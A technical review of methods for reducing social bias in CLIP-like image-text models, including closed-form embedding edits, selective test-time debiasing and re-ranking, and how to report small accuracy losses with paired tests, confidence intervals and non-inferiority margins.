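Suppose the attribute part has length a = 0.2. Then b = 0.980, E = 0.301 and α* = 0.077, so the edit keeps 38% of the attribute part. This share is nearly the same for any small a, because the distance V is then close to (a − α)²/2 and its maximum is close to a²/2. With x = α/a, the condition becomes x = (1 − x)², which gives x = 0.38.

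Dividing both quantities by their maximum is itself a decision about how much accuracy to trade for fairness, even though the formula seems to remove the need for one. Without that division, the same procedure would give α = 0.017 in this example and keep less than a tenth of the attribute part.

Lian and colleagues call their solution "Pareto-optimal", which means that no other edit both leaves less of the attribute and stays closer to the original embedding. Their proof shows that every α from 0 to a has this property, including full removal, so Pareto optimality is not evidence that the edit preserves accuracy.

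### A guarantee that rules out very little

The limit introduced earlier guarantees that the method changes the similarity of an image and a text by at most √(2ℓ<sub>image</sub>) + √(2ℓ<sub>text</sub>), where each ℓ is the value of V for that embedding. If a is 0.2 for both the image and the text, full removal gives V = 1 − b = 0.0202, so each square root is 0.20 and the similarity can change by up to 0.40. The partial edit gives V = 0.0077, which lowers the limit to 0.25.

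A change of up to 0.25 in each similarity is still very large for CLIP. In Lian and colleagues' image-generation test, the average match between pictures and their prompts was 32.8 on a scale where 100 stands for a cosine similarity of 1, so a typical similarity for a good match is about 0.33. The limit guarantees that two candidates keep their order only if their similarities differ by more than 0.50. The similarities of two captions that both fit an image reasonably well are much closer than that.

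A tighter limit holds if the edit uses the same single attribute direction for images and texts. Let s be 1 if the attribute parts of the image and the text point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways, and let r be the cosine similarity of their remaining parts. Before the edit, the similarity is a²s + (1 − a²)r. Afterwards it is α²s + (1 − α²)r. It therefore changes by exactly

$$(a^2-\alpha^2)(r-s)$$

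which is at most 2(a² − α²) in size. With a = 0.2, the largest possible change is 0.080 for full removal and 0.068 for the partial edit. These limits are far more useful, but a change of 0.068 could still reverse a lead of 0.05.

The calculation also suggests that keeping 38% of the attribute isn't what protects accuracy. The attribute's contribution to a similarity is the product of its parts in the image and the text. In the example, this product falls by 85%, from 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.040 to 0.077 × 0.077 = 0.006. For retrieval and zero-shot classification, the partial edit therefore has nearly the same effect as full removal along the same direction.

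Any advantage over earlier projections more likely comes from the choice of direction, which preserves the content that the group prompts share. Comparing recall at α* with recall at α = 0, using the same direction, would test this. In their ablations, Lian and colleagues vary the prompts, the language model and the encoder, but report only measures of bias.

### The scores after the closed-form edit

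The guarantee doesn't cover F1 or Recall@K, so the measured scores matter more. The table shows the scores before and after the edit, in per cent. The CelebA column shows F1 for hair colour.

| Model | COCO Recall@5 | Flickr30K Recall@5 | FACET macro F1 | CelebA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 83.8 to 81.1 | 91.0 to 90.4 | 70.8 to 70.7 | 54.0 to 56.5 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 71.4 to 68.3 | 78.5 to 76.6 | 59.2 to 58.6 | 60.7 to 58.5 |
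| BLIP | 93.9 to 92.2 | 93.9 to 93.3 | 68.4 to 68.4 | 46.9 to 54.8 |

The losses of 1.7 to 3.1 points on COCO are several times the reported variation, which is about half a point or less. The losses on FACET are small for all three models and indistinguishable from zero for two of them. The older methods lost considerably more in the same tests, so this is the best retrieval result among the methods Lian and colleagues compared.

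The effect on bias also varied. On ViT-L/14, gender MaxSkew@1000 on Flickr30K fell from 0.203 to 0.118. On FACET, the edit barely reduced accuracy, but the largest gap between men and women in how often the model recognised an occupation fell only from 49.8 to 47.5 points.

In image generation, human annotators found the requested gender in 74.6% of the pictures after the edit, almost the same as the original 75.4%. But the automatic score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell by about a quarter, from 32.8 to 24.2. The annotators judged only gender, and only for five prompts, so they could have missed other ways the pictures got worse.

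All of these tests use pictures of people, so a model could keep its FACET score while getting worse at other tasks, such as distinguishing terrier breeds. Lian and colleagues didn't report ImageNet accuracy, which could have revealed such a loss.

### Debiasing only the sensitive queries

A search for a tram has nothing to do with gender, so not debiasing it avoids any loss of accuracy. Hirota and colleagues applied this idea during training by neutralising only captions about people. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* applies it while the model is in use, with a method, RG-TTA, that determines for each query whether to debias.

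RG-TTA starts by finding the best match y for a query q. It then compares how similar y is to the query with how similar y is, on average, to a set A of examples that represent the protected groups. It counts the query as sensitive if

$$S(q,y)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{g\in A}S(g,y)<0.02$$

where S is the cosine similarity. Suppose the best match for "a photo of a doctor" has a similarity of 0.27 to the query and an average similarity of 0.26 to "a photo of a male person" and "a photo of a female person". The difference is 0.01, so RG-TTA debiases the query. If the best match for "a photo of a tram" has similarities of 0.28 and 0.15, it doesn't. When the query is an image, as in ImageNet classification, the examples in A are photos of faces.

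The method next adjusts the encoder that handles the query, using a reward for each candidate k:

$$r_k=(s_k-\bar{s})-\delta\lambda d_k$$

Here s<sub>k</sub> is the similarity between the query and the candidate, computed by a separate, fixed ViT-L/14 model, and s̄ is its average over the candidates. The indicator δ is 1 for a sensitive query and 0 otherwise. The number d<sub>k</sub> is positive if the candidate is from an over-represented group and negative if it is from an under-represented one, and λ sets the strength of debiasing. After a few training steps, RG-TTA ranks the candidates with the adjusted encoder, then restores the original weights for the next query.

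With this method, the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-B/32 rose 6.4 points, from 63.39% to 69.76%, while gender MaxSkew on UTKFace fell from 0.066 to 0.054. The model appears to have become both more accurate and less biased.

### The gain comes from a stronger model

The reward contains information from ViT-L/14, which scores 75.55% on ImageNet by itself. Training a weaker model to agree with a stronger one is an effective way to improve it, with or without debiasing. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* includes a test that replaces the large reward model with one of the same size as the model being adjusted:

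| Version | ViT-B/32, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 63.39% | 68.31% |
| RG-TTA with ViT-L/14 as reward model | 69.76% | 70.38% |
| RG-TTA with a reward model of the same size | 64.18% | 68.74% |

Without the stronger reward model, the accuracy gain shrinks from 6.4 points to 0.8 for ViT-B/32 and from 2.1 to 0.4 for ViT-B/16. The reduction in gender bias hardly depends on the reward model. ViT-B/32 has a MaxSkew of 0.057 when the reward model is the same size. When ViT-L/14 serves as its own reward model, its accuracy rises by only 0.12 points.

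Even the remaining gain can't come from debiasing. RG-TTA classed only 0.1% of ImageNet images as sensitive, or about 50 of the 50,000 validation images. If debiasing had changed the result for every one of them, accuracy would have moved by at most 0.1 points. The part of the reward that improves matching must account for the rest.

A second ablation separates matching from debiasing directly. It used ViT-B/16 with ViT-L/14 as the reward model, and age as the attribute:

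| What the reward includes | ImageNet accuracy | Age MaxSkew on UTKFace |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original CLIP) | 68.31% | 0.421 |
| Matching only | 70.41% | 0.604 |
| Matching, plus debiasing for every query | 53.98% | 0.149 |
| Matching, plus debiasing for sensitive queries | 70.36% | 0.151 |

On ImageNet, adding selective debiasing lowered accuracy by only 0.05 points, whereas debiasing every query lowered it by 16.4 points. Better matching alone made the age bias worse, so the higher accuracy and lower bias came from different parts of the method.

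RG-TTA has to run ViT-L/14 on every query to compute the reward, so anyone who wants the extra accuracy could simply use that model's answers and get 75.55% without adjusting anything. RG-TTA also takes 111 milliseconds to process an ordinary query and 467 for a sensitive one, compared with 4.5 for the original ViT-B/16 model.

### Where selection is less reliable

ImageNet is an easy case for selective debiasing because few of its classes involve people. Retrieval is harder because many captions describe a person, and the gate should often treat these as sensitive. With ViT-L/14 as the reward model, ViT-B/32's text-to-image Recall@5 on Flickr30K rose from 83.5% to 86.6%. The paper doesn't repeat this test with a reward model of the same size or report how many Flickr30K queries the gate selected, so the gain could hide a loss from debiasing.

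Debiasing did lower accuracy in one retrieval test, a search of FACET for people of a stated gender, with queries such as "a photo of a male doctor". The gate classified these queries as sensitive even though they specified a gender. The share of results with the right gender fell from 69.2% to 67.2% in the top 10 and from 64.9% to 62.3% in the top 50. Without the matching reward, the top-10 share was 53.2%, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random between two equally common genders.

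The gate also produces false positives and false negatives. On ImageNet, it selected a picture of a cake because of the human figurines on top, and another picture because of bystanders in the background. On FACET, it sometimes missed a sensitive query when objects or scenery dominated the best match.

The threshold of 0.02 doesn't transfer to every model. On BLIP, it selected 8.1% of ImageNet images instead of 0.1%, so the researchers had to choose a new one. If debiasing lowered accuracy on those images by 16.4 points, as it did across ImageNet on CLIP, overall accuracy would fall by about 1.3 points (8.1% of 16.4). The paper reports BLIP's bias with the new threshold, but not its accuracy.

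### Correcting single attention heads

Selection can also apply to parts of the model. An attention head is a small unit of a vision transformer that collects information from different parts of the image. The final image embedding is largely the sum of contributions from many heads. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) look for the heads that cause biased predictions and leave the others unchanged.

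The method finds these heads using pictures in which the class and the misleading feature disagree, such as water birds on land. A head that contributes more to the wrong answers than to the right ones probably responds to the background. The method replaces that head's output with its average over all images, so the output no longer varies with the background. It also strengthens heads that seem to recognise the class, using GPT-4o's descriptions of visual differences.

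Yeo and colleagues report a gain of more than 50% in worst-group accuracy over earlier methods that need no training. Their main tests cover birds, animals in unusual surroundings, people at work and faces. These tests measure the biases that the method targets, so they don't show whether it lowers accuracy on ImageNet or in matching images with captions. The correction applies to every image, so it could hurt accuracy on classes such as "seashore" or "valley", where a head that recognises land backgrounds may help. The reported gain may also come partly from the class descriptions, which add information about the task.

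Another method from 2025, PRISM, uses a language model to guide a projection of the embeddings. Lian and colleagues found that it lowered macro F1 on FACET from 70.8% to 69.0% on ViT-L/14, and from 59.2% to 50.5% on ResNet-50.

### Reordering results leaves classification untouched

Re-ranking, which LinkedIn used for its candidate searches, is the simplest way to keep zero-shot and few-shot accuracy unchanged, but it can still change retrieval scores. Suppose the five highest-scoring images for a query all show men, and the target is equal numbers of men and women. Geyik and colleagues' simplest algorithm keeps the top image first and moves the highest-scoring image of a woman up to second place. It then continues to alternate, so the images of men that ranked second to fifth drop to third, fifth, seventh and ninth.

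In this example, Recall@1 can't change, because the top result is the same. Recall@5 falls if the correct image was fourth or fifth, and rises if it shows a woman who moved into the top five. The average effect depends on how often each happens. Mistakes in the group labels would also move images unnecessarily.

Accuracy loss is easiest to avoid when the query states a gender. An equal split between men and women would fill half the results for "a man with a red helmet" with women, so the search engine should keep the original order. It can still apply the split when the query is neutral, as in "a person with a red helmet".

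## How should results be reported so that small losses are not hidden?

Most of the losses described so far are smaller than ten points, and many are smaller than one. An average, a combined score or sampling noise can hide a loss of that size, even when every number in a paper is correct. Researchers can apply most of the remedies without new experiments by reporting their existing results more fully.

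### Averages let gains cancel losses

If a debiased model gains 0.5 points on each of eight datasets and loses 4 points on a ninth, its average change is zero. If the ninth dataset is the only one with images of people, the average hides a large loss on the images that debiasing is most likely to affect. Averaging over models can also hide a large loss. For example, DeAR's mean loss on facial expressions was less than half the loss of its ViT-B/32 version.

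Counting gains and losses can still hide a loss because it ignores their size. A sign test gives the probability of a count at least this lopsided if gains and losses were equally likely. For eight gains and one loss, p = 0.04, which looks like evidence of improvement. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also considers the size of the changes and gives p = 0.15. But it only ranks them by size, so a loss of 40 points would produce the same p-value as a loss of 4.

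An average also depends on how many tasks of each kind a benchmark includes. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025) showed this in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, using VTAB, a set of 19 image tasks. A model called Rotation came sixth, with an average accuracy of 60.4% against 68.0% for the leader. When the researchers gave most of the weight to tasks about the structure of a scene, such as judging an object's orientation, Rotation came first. It also rose to third among the top six when they averaged each model's rank on every task instead of its accuracy. Average ranks ignore the margins between models, so many narrow wins can also hide a single large loss.

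Researchers can avoid hiding small losses by reporting the change on every dataset in a table. Below it, they can give the worst change, the number of gains and losses, and separate averages for tasks with and without people, since Alabdulmohsin and colleagues advise assessing the two separately. In the example, the averages would be −4 points for tasks with people and +0.5 points for tasks without.

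A more elaborate option is a hierarchical model, which estimates results for all the tasks together and pulls uncertain ones towards the values it predicts. Longjohn and colleagues simulated two models that differed on only one of three tasks, and that task had just 200 questions. The ordinary interval for the average difference included zero, while the hierarchical model correctly identified the better model. But its strong prior assumptions already favoured that model. For debiasing, this adjustment could make a real loss on a small dataset of people look smaller, so papers should also report the unadjusted changes.

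### A combined score puts a price on accuracy

Zhang and colleagues propose a single score called ABLE, short for Alignment and Bias Level Evaluation. It is the harmonic mean of zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, a, and a fairness term, f:

$$\text{ABLE}=\frac{2}{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{f}},\qquad f=e^{-\text{MaxSkew}}$$

For a single query, f is the target share of the most over-represented group divided by its actual share. If half the results should show men and 62% do, f is 0.5/0.62 = 0.81.

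Zhang and colleagues argue that a debiasing method has to achieve both fairness and performance, but the usual measures cover only one of them. Their measure, ABLE, uses a harmonic mean, an idea taken from the F1 score. This mean is low if either part is low, so a useless model can't score well just by being unbiased. A model with no skew and an ImageNet accuracy of 0.1%, which is what guessing among 1,000 classes achieves, would have an ordinary average of about 50% but an ABLE of 0.2%. A single score also makes it easy to rank methods.

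ABLE can hide a loss of accuracy because a reduction in skew can offset it. The original ViT-B/16 model has an accuracy of 68.3% and a gender MaxSkew of 0.218, which gives an ABLE of 73.9%. If debiasing cuts the skew to 0.080 and accuracy falls to 61.6%, ABLE is still 73.9%. Near the starting point, each reduction of 0.01 in MaxSkew offsets a loss of about 0.6 points of accuracy. This trade-off is built into the formula, and a user may not agree with it.

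Zhang and colleagues' own results include several losses that ABLE hides:

| Backbone, method and attribute | ImageNet accuracy | Image-to-text Recall@5 | ABLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, Biased Prompts, gender | 68.31% to 65.07% | 96.4% to 94.3% | 73.87% to 73.78% |
| ViT-H/14, CLIP-clip, gender | 77.95% to 76.35% | 99.5% to 97.8% | 80.14% to 81.34% |
| ViT-L/14, Biased Prompts, age | 75.55% to 74.00% | 97.2% to 94.5% | 60.96% to 64.34% |
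| ViT-L/14, joint removal, age | 75.55% to 75.26% | 97.2% to 97.1% | 60.96% to 64.25% |

In the first row, accuracy fell by more than three points, but ABLE fell by less than a tenth of a point. In the second, accuracy and recall both fell, but ABLE rose. The last two rows have almost the same ABLE, although Biased Prompts lost far more accuracy and recall than joint removal.

ABLE also doesn't include retrieval performance. When Berg and colleagues used CLIP-clip to remove 112 dimensions from CLIP's embeddings, text-to-image Recall@5 on Flickr30K fell by 7.4 points and ImageNet accuracy fell by 3.5 points. But ABLE, calculated from their figures, rose from 73.2% to 76.2%.

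### Plot the whole curve

Researchers can run each method at several strengths and plot accuracy against the remaining bias, rather than deciding in advance how much accuracy a given reduction in bias is worth. Readers can then choose the level of bias they accept and read off the accuracy. Each kind of task needs its own curve, because retrieval accuracy may drop sharply over a range of bias where classification accuracy barely changes.

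A curve also makes comparisons between methods fairer. Prompt Array's best version had an ImageNet accuracy of 67.6% at a MaxSkew of 0.113. The nearest CLIP-clip result was 67.4%, at a slightly higher skew of 0.122. Linear interpolation between this result and CLIP-clip's next one gives an accuracy of 66.9% at a skew of 0.113. CLIP-clip's accuracy falls faster as the skew approaches zero, so the true figure is probably between 66.9% and 67.4%, which would put Prompt Array's lead at equal bias between 0.2 and 0.7 points.

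Scores at the left end of the curve need careful interpretation, because MaxSkew can't be negative and chance alone pushes it above zero. If a ranking of faces ignored gender completely, the top 1,000 would still rarely contain exactly 500 men, and the typical imbalance would give a MaxSkew of about 0.025. A method that reduces the score from 0.04 to 0.03 is therefore close to the point where further improvement can't be measured, and it makes little sense to give up accuracy for that reduction.

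### Is a quarter of a point just noise?

When Zhang and colleagues removed gender bias from ViT-B/16 with joint removal, ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.31% to 68.05%, or 130 more mistakes on 50,000 images.

If the two scores came from separate sets of 50,000 images, each would have a standard error of about 0.21 points. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar images would give. The difference between the scores would have a standard error of about 0.29 points. The fall divided by that standard error, known as z, would be 0.9. Researchers usually require a z of at least 1.96 to call a difference significant, so this fall would look like random variation.

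But both models labelled the same images, and most images are equally easy or hard for both. A paired test uses only the images on which one model is right and the other wrong. Let b be the number that only the original model gets right, and c the number that only the debiased model gets right. Then

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Suppose 4% of the images, or 2,000, change between right and wrong. With 130 more mistakes, 1,065 images go from right to wrong (b) and 935 go from wrong to right (c), so z is 130/√2,000 = 2.9. The same fall is now clearly significant, with a 95% interval from −0.44 to −0.08 points. This is McNemar's test. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses an exact version, which is better when few items change.

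Zhang and colleagues don't report what share of images only one of the two models labelled correctly. If that share is below about 9%, the fall in accuracy is statistically significant. Readers can't work out the share from the two accuracies, so researchers should publish whether each model labelled each image correctly. For ImageNet, this takes one bit per image, or about 6 kilobytes per model.

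*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons for language models, and the same calculation works for any test that marks each item right or wrong. The paper suggests a table showing the difference between two models' scores, the standard error of that difference, a 95% interval and the correlation between the scores. Pairing helps more when the models are similar. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared over 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the paired standard error is usually about as large as the standard error of a single model's score. On ImageNet this would be 0.21 points, so a fall of 0.26 points would not be significant. A lightly edited CLIP model should agree with the original much more often than two separately developed models agree with each other, so the paired standard error should be smaller.

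Papers should report a confidence interval for the difference between two models' scores, as well as an error bar for each score. Longjohn and colleagues recommend this, and warn against treating overlap between the separate intervals as evidence of no difference. For example, the 95% intervals for 68.31% and 68.05% overlap for about two-thirds of their length, although the paired difference may be significant. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends an interval for the difference, because comparing models on the same items cancels the noise they share.

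Lian and colleagues resampled their test sets and report a Flickr30K Recall@5 of 91.0 ± 0.6% before their edit and 90.4 ± 0.5% after it. If the ± figures are standard deviations, z for this 0.6-point loss is 0.8 when the two errors are uncorrelated and 2.3 when their correlation is 0.9. For COCO, they report a spread of 0.3 points around 83.8%. Resampling 1,368 independent queries should give a spread of about 1.0 point, so the paper would need to explain how it calculated the 0.3.

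The 130 extra mistakes are certain, because a model with fixed weights gives the same labels every time. The statistical uncertainty is about how the models would perform on other images of the same kind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on this distinction by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026). NIST's *New Report* explains that benchmark accuracy covers only the questions in the test, while generalised accuracy covers the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a paper should state which one its intervals describe.

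### Small test sets and repeated captions

The usual Flickr30K test set has only 1,000 images, so each image counts for 0.1 percentage points of recall in image-to-text retrieval. If a debiased model fails on 20 images that the original got right and succeeds on 10 that it got wrong, Recall@5 falls by one point, and an exact paired test gives p = 0.10. If the same proportions of images changed on ImageNet's 50,000-image validation set, accuracy would also fall by one point, but z would be almost 13.

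In text-to-image retrieval, each of the 1,000 images has five captions, but captions of the same photo are not independent, so they provide less evidence than 5,000 captions of different photos would. If debiasing makes a photo of a bride harder to find, it may do so for all five captions. Suppose recall falls by 1.2 points, or 60 of 5,000 captions, and 400 captions change between success and failure. If these changes were independent, z would be 60/√400 = 3.0. If the changes for captions of the same image have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, and z falls to 2.0.

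The effect can be larger. Miller calculated standard errors for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that share a passage made the standard error three times as large.

Researchers can avoid estimating the correlation by resampling whole images:

1. Rank the full, fixed pool of images for every caption, and record whether each model succeeds.
2. Draw 1,000 images at random with replacement, and take all five captions of each one.
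3. Calculate the difference in recall between the models on those captions.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The ranking has to be done before the images are drawn, or duplicates of them would enter the pool and change how hard the search is. This method doesn't show how the loss would change in a different pool, such as one with more near matches. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a formula for comparing two models on grouped data like this without resampling. The formula works for measures built from counts of correct and incorrect predictions.

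### "No significant difference" doesn't mean equal

A small test can miss a real loss. Suppose recall falls by 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to +1.0. The fall isn't significant, but the result is compatible with a loss of two points. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that such a result may mean that two methods are equivalent or that the test was too weak to detect a difference.

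In a non-inferiority test, researchers first choose a margin, the largest loss in accuracy they would accept, before running the experiment. They start by assuming that the true loss is at least that large, whereas a standard significance test starts by assuming no loss. If the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss is below the margin, they can reject their starting assumption and conclude that the loss is acceptably small.

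In the ImageNet example, the paired interval runs from −0.44 to −0.08 points, so the debiased model passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.5 points. It is significantly worse than the original, but by an acceptable amount. Without pairing, the interval would run from −0.84 to +0.32, so the fall wouldn't be significant, but the model would fail the test. A careless reader of the unpaired result might report no loss, although the data don't rule out a loss of 0.8 points.

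An equivalence test limits gains as well as losses, so the interval must lie between minus and plus the margin. Users worried only about losses need just the non-inferiority test. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a 90% interval for equivalence, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. The 95% interval is a little stricter.

The choice of margin can hide a loss. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses 2 points because its test of 2,000 items can't detect much smaller differences. That is reasonable for its purpose, and it advises a smaller margin where mistakes have serious consequences. But if the margin depended only on what the test could detect, a less precise test would allow larger losses. For debiasing, 2 points would be too large, because every loss that joint removal caused on ViT-B/16 was smaller than that. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy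 in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) justifies its margin better. It sets the margin at 0.005 in AUC before any calculation, partly because a smaller difference would not affect any plausible use and partly because 0.005 is a tenth of the effect under study.

Ruling out a small loss takes a large test set. If debiasing causes no overall loss but 4% of images switch between correct and incorrect, a test needs about 12,600 images for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 0.5 points with a 95% interval. With 1,000 images, the size of Flickr30K's usual test set, the smallest loss it could rule out that reliably is about 1.8 points. Flickr30K can therefore reveal a large loss, but it can't reliably show that a loss is smaller than half a point.

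### More datasets and more training runs

Testing many datasets makes false alarms more likely. If debiasing changes nothing, nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result. Holm's correction reduces this risk by requiring the smallest of the nine p-values to be below 0.05/9, the next below 0.05/8, and so on. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies such corrections to all comparisons, including any that a researcher might leave out of the paper.

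Correcting for multiple tests can also hide a loss. The paired result for ImageNet has a p-value of about 0.004, which is below Holm's first threshold for nine tests (0.0056) but above the one for 20 (0.0025). A developer could therefore make a real loss non-significant by adding irrelevant benchmarks. Reporting each uncorrected interval next to the corrected result keeps the loss visible. A claim that the loss is below the margin on every dataset needs no correction, because every test has to pass.

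Training adds another source of uncertainty. A user who downloads one finished model needs to know only how that model performs. But a claim about a method, such as data balancing, should also hold for other training runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) separates variation between runs, which only more runs can reduce, from variation between test items, which a larger test set reduces. In simplified form, the standard error of the difference between two methods is

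$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{n}}$$

where R is the number of runs per method and n the number of test items. The two σ² are the variance between runs and the variance between items in how much the methods differ.

Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, and σ² for the items is 0.1, roughly its value if 10% of them changed. With three runs per method, the standard error is 0.28 points on ImageNet's 50,000 images and 1.03 points on a test of 1,000 images. Training 12 models per method reduces the standard error to 0.19 points on ImageNet, but only to 1.01 on the smaller test.

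Reporting only the spread of scores across training seeds leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test examples. Wang makes this point about language models, where researchers often run a model several times on the same questions. In the M4 experiments, 10-shot accuracy on ImageNet varied by about 0.1 points between seeds, but that figure doesn't include the noise from the choice of test images. Three runs are also few for estimating any spread. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* only described the results of its five paired runs, because five were too few for a meaningful test.

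According to Executive Gov, a 2026 draft from NIST on testing language models recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the test supports. The draft doesn't cover debiasing, so researchers still have to choose suitable tasks, controls and margins.

### A worked reporting table

The table uses invented figures to show how a complete result might look. The researchers set a margin of 1 point before the experiment. The control received the same extra training on captioned photos as the debiased model, but no debiasing. Gender MaxSkew@1000 on faces not used in training was 0.22 for the original model, 0.23 for the control and 0.10 for the debiased model. Retrieval scores are Recall@5, and all scores are in per cent.

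| Test | Test items | Original | Control | Debiased | Change from control, with 95% interval | Loss below 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 50,000 images | 68.3 | 68.4 | 68.1 | −0.3 (−0.5 to −0.1) | Yes |
| ImageNet, 10-shot | 50,000 images, 10 draws | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.1 | +0.1 (−0.2 to +0.4) | Yes |
| FACET occupations, zero-shot | 15,000 images | 60.0 | 60.3 | 58.2 | −2.1 (−2.6 to −1.6) | No |
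| COCO, text-to-image | 25,000 captions of 5,000 images | 58.0 | 59.5 | 58.7 | −0.8 (−1.3 to −0.3) | Unclear |
| COCO, image-to-text | 5,000 images | 76.5 | 77.0 | 76.8 | −0.2 (−0.9 to +0.5) | Yes |
| Flickr30K, text-to-image | 5,000 captions of 1,000 images | 85.5 | 86.9 | 86.3 | −0.6 (−1.8 to +0.6) | Unclear |
| Flickr30K, image-to-text | 1,000 images | 96.4 | 96.6 | 96.7 | +0.1 (−0.8 to +1.0) | Yes |

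A short summary that compared the debiased model only with the original could easily miss the losses. In that comparison, the debiased model improved on five of seven tests, and its average change was very close to zero. Compared with the control, it got worse on five of the seven, and its average change across all seven was −0.5 points. The average was −0.1 points on the two ImageNet tests and −0.7 on the five with more people. The largest loss was 2.1 points, on occupations.

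The two results are "unclear" for different reasons. On COCO, the loss is statistically significant but may be larger or smaller than the margin. On Flickr30K, the test is too small to show whether there is any loss.

Before trusting such a table, a reader can check five things:

- The control has the same backbone, prompts, extra data and outside help as the debiased model. Otherwise, training on Flickr30K captions or learning from a stronger model can look like a benefit of debiasing.
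- Competing methods have the same remaining bias, measured on the same images and queries. If they don't, the paper shows a curve for each method.
- Retrieval results cover both directions and state the number of images, the captions per image and whether anyone removed gendered words from the captions.
- Few-shot tests use the same labelled images for both models, repeat the comparison over several draws and tune the classifier's regularisation separately for each model.
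- The researchers chose the prompts, the strength of debiasing and the stopping point on validation data, and left the test data untouched until the end. Suppose ten settings are equally good and their errors on a 1,000-image test are independent, each with a standard error of 0.6 points. Picking the best one on that test would then exaggerate its score by about a point. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that study AI evaluation, advises evaluators who adjust a test repeatedly to record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.
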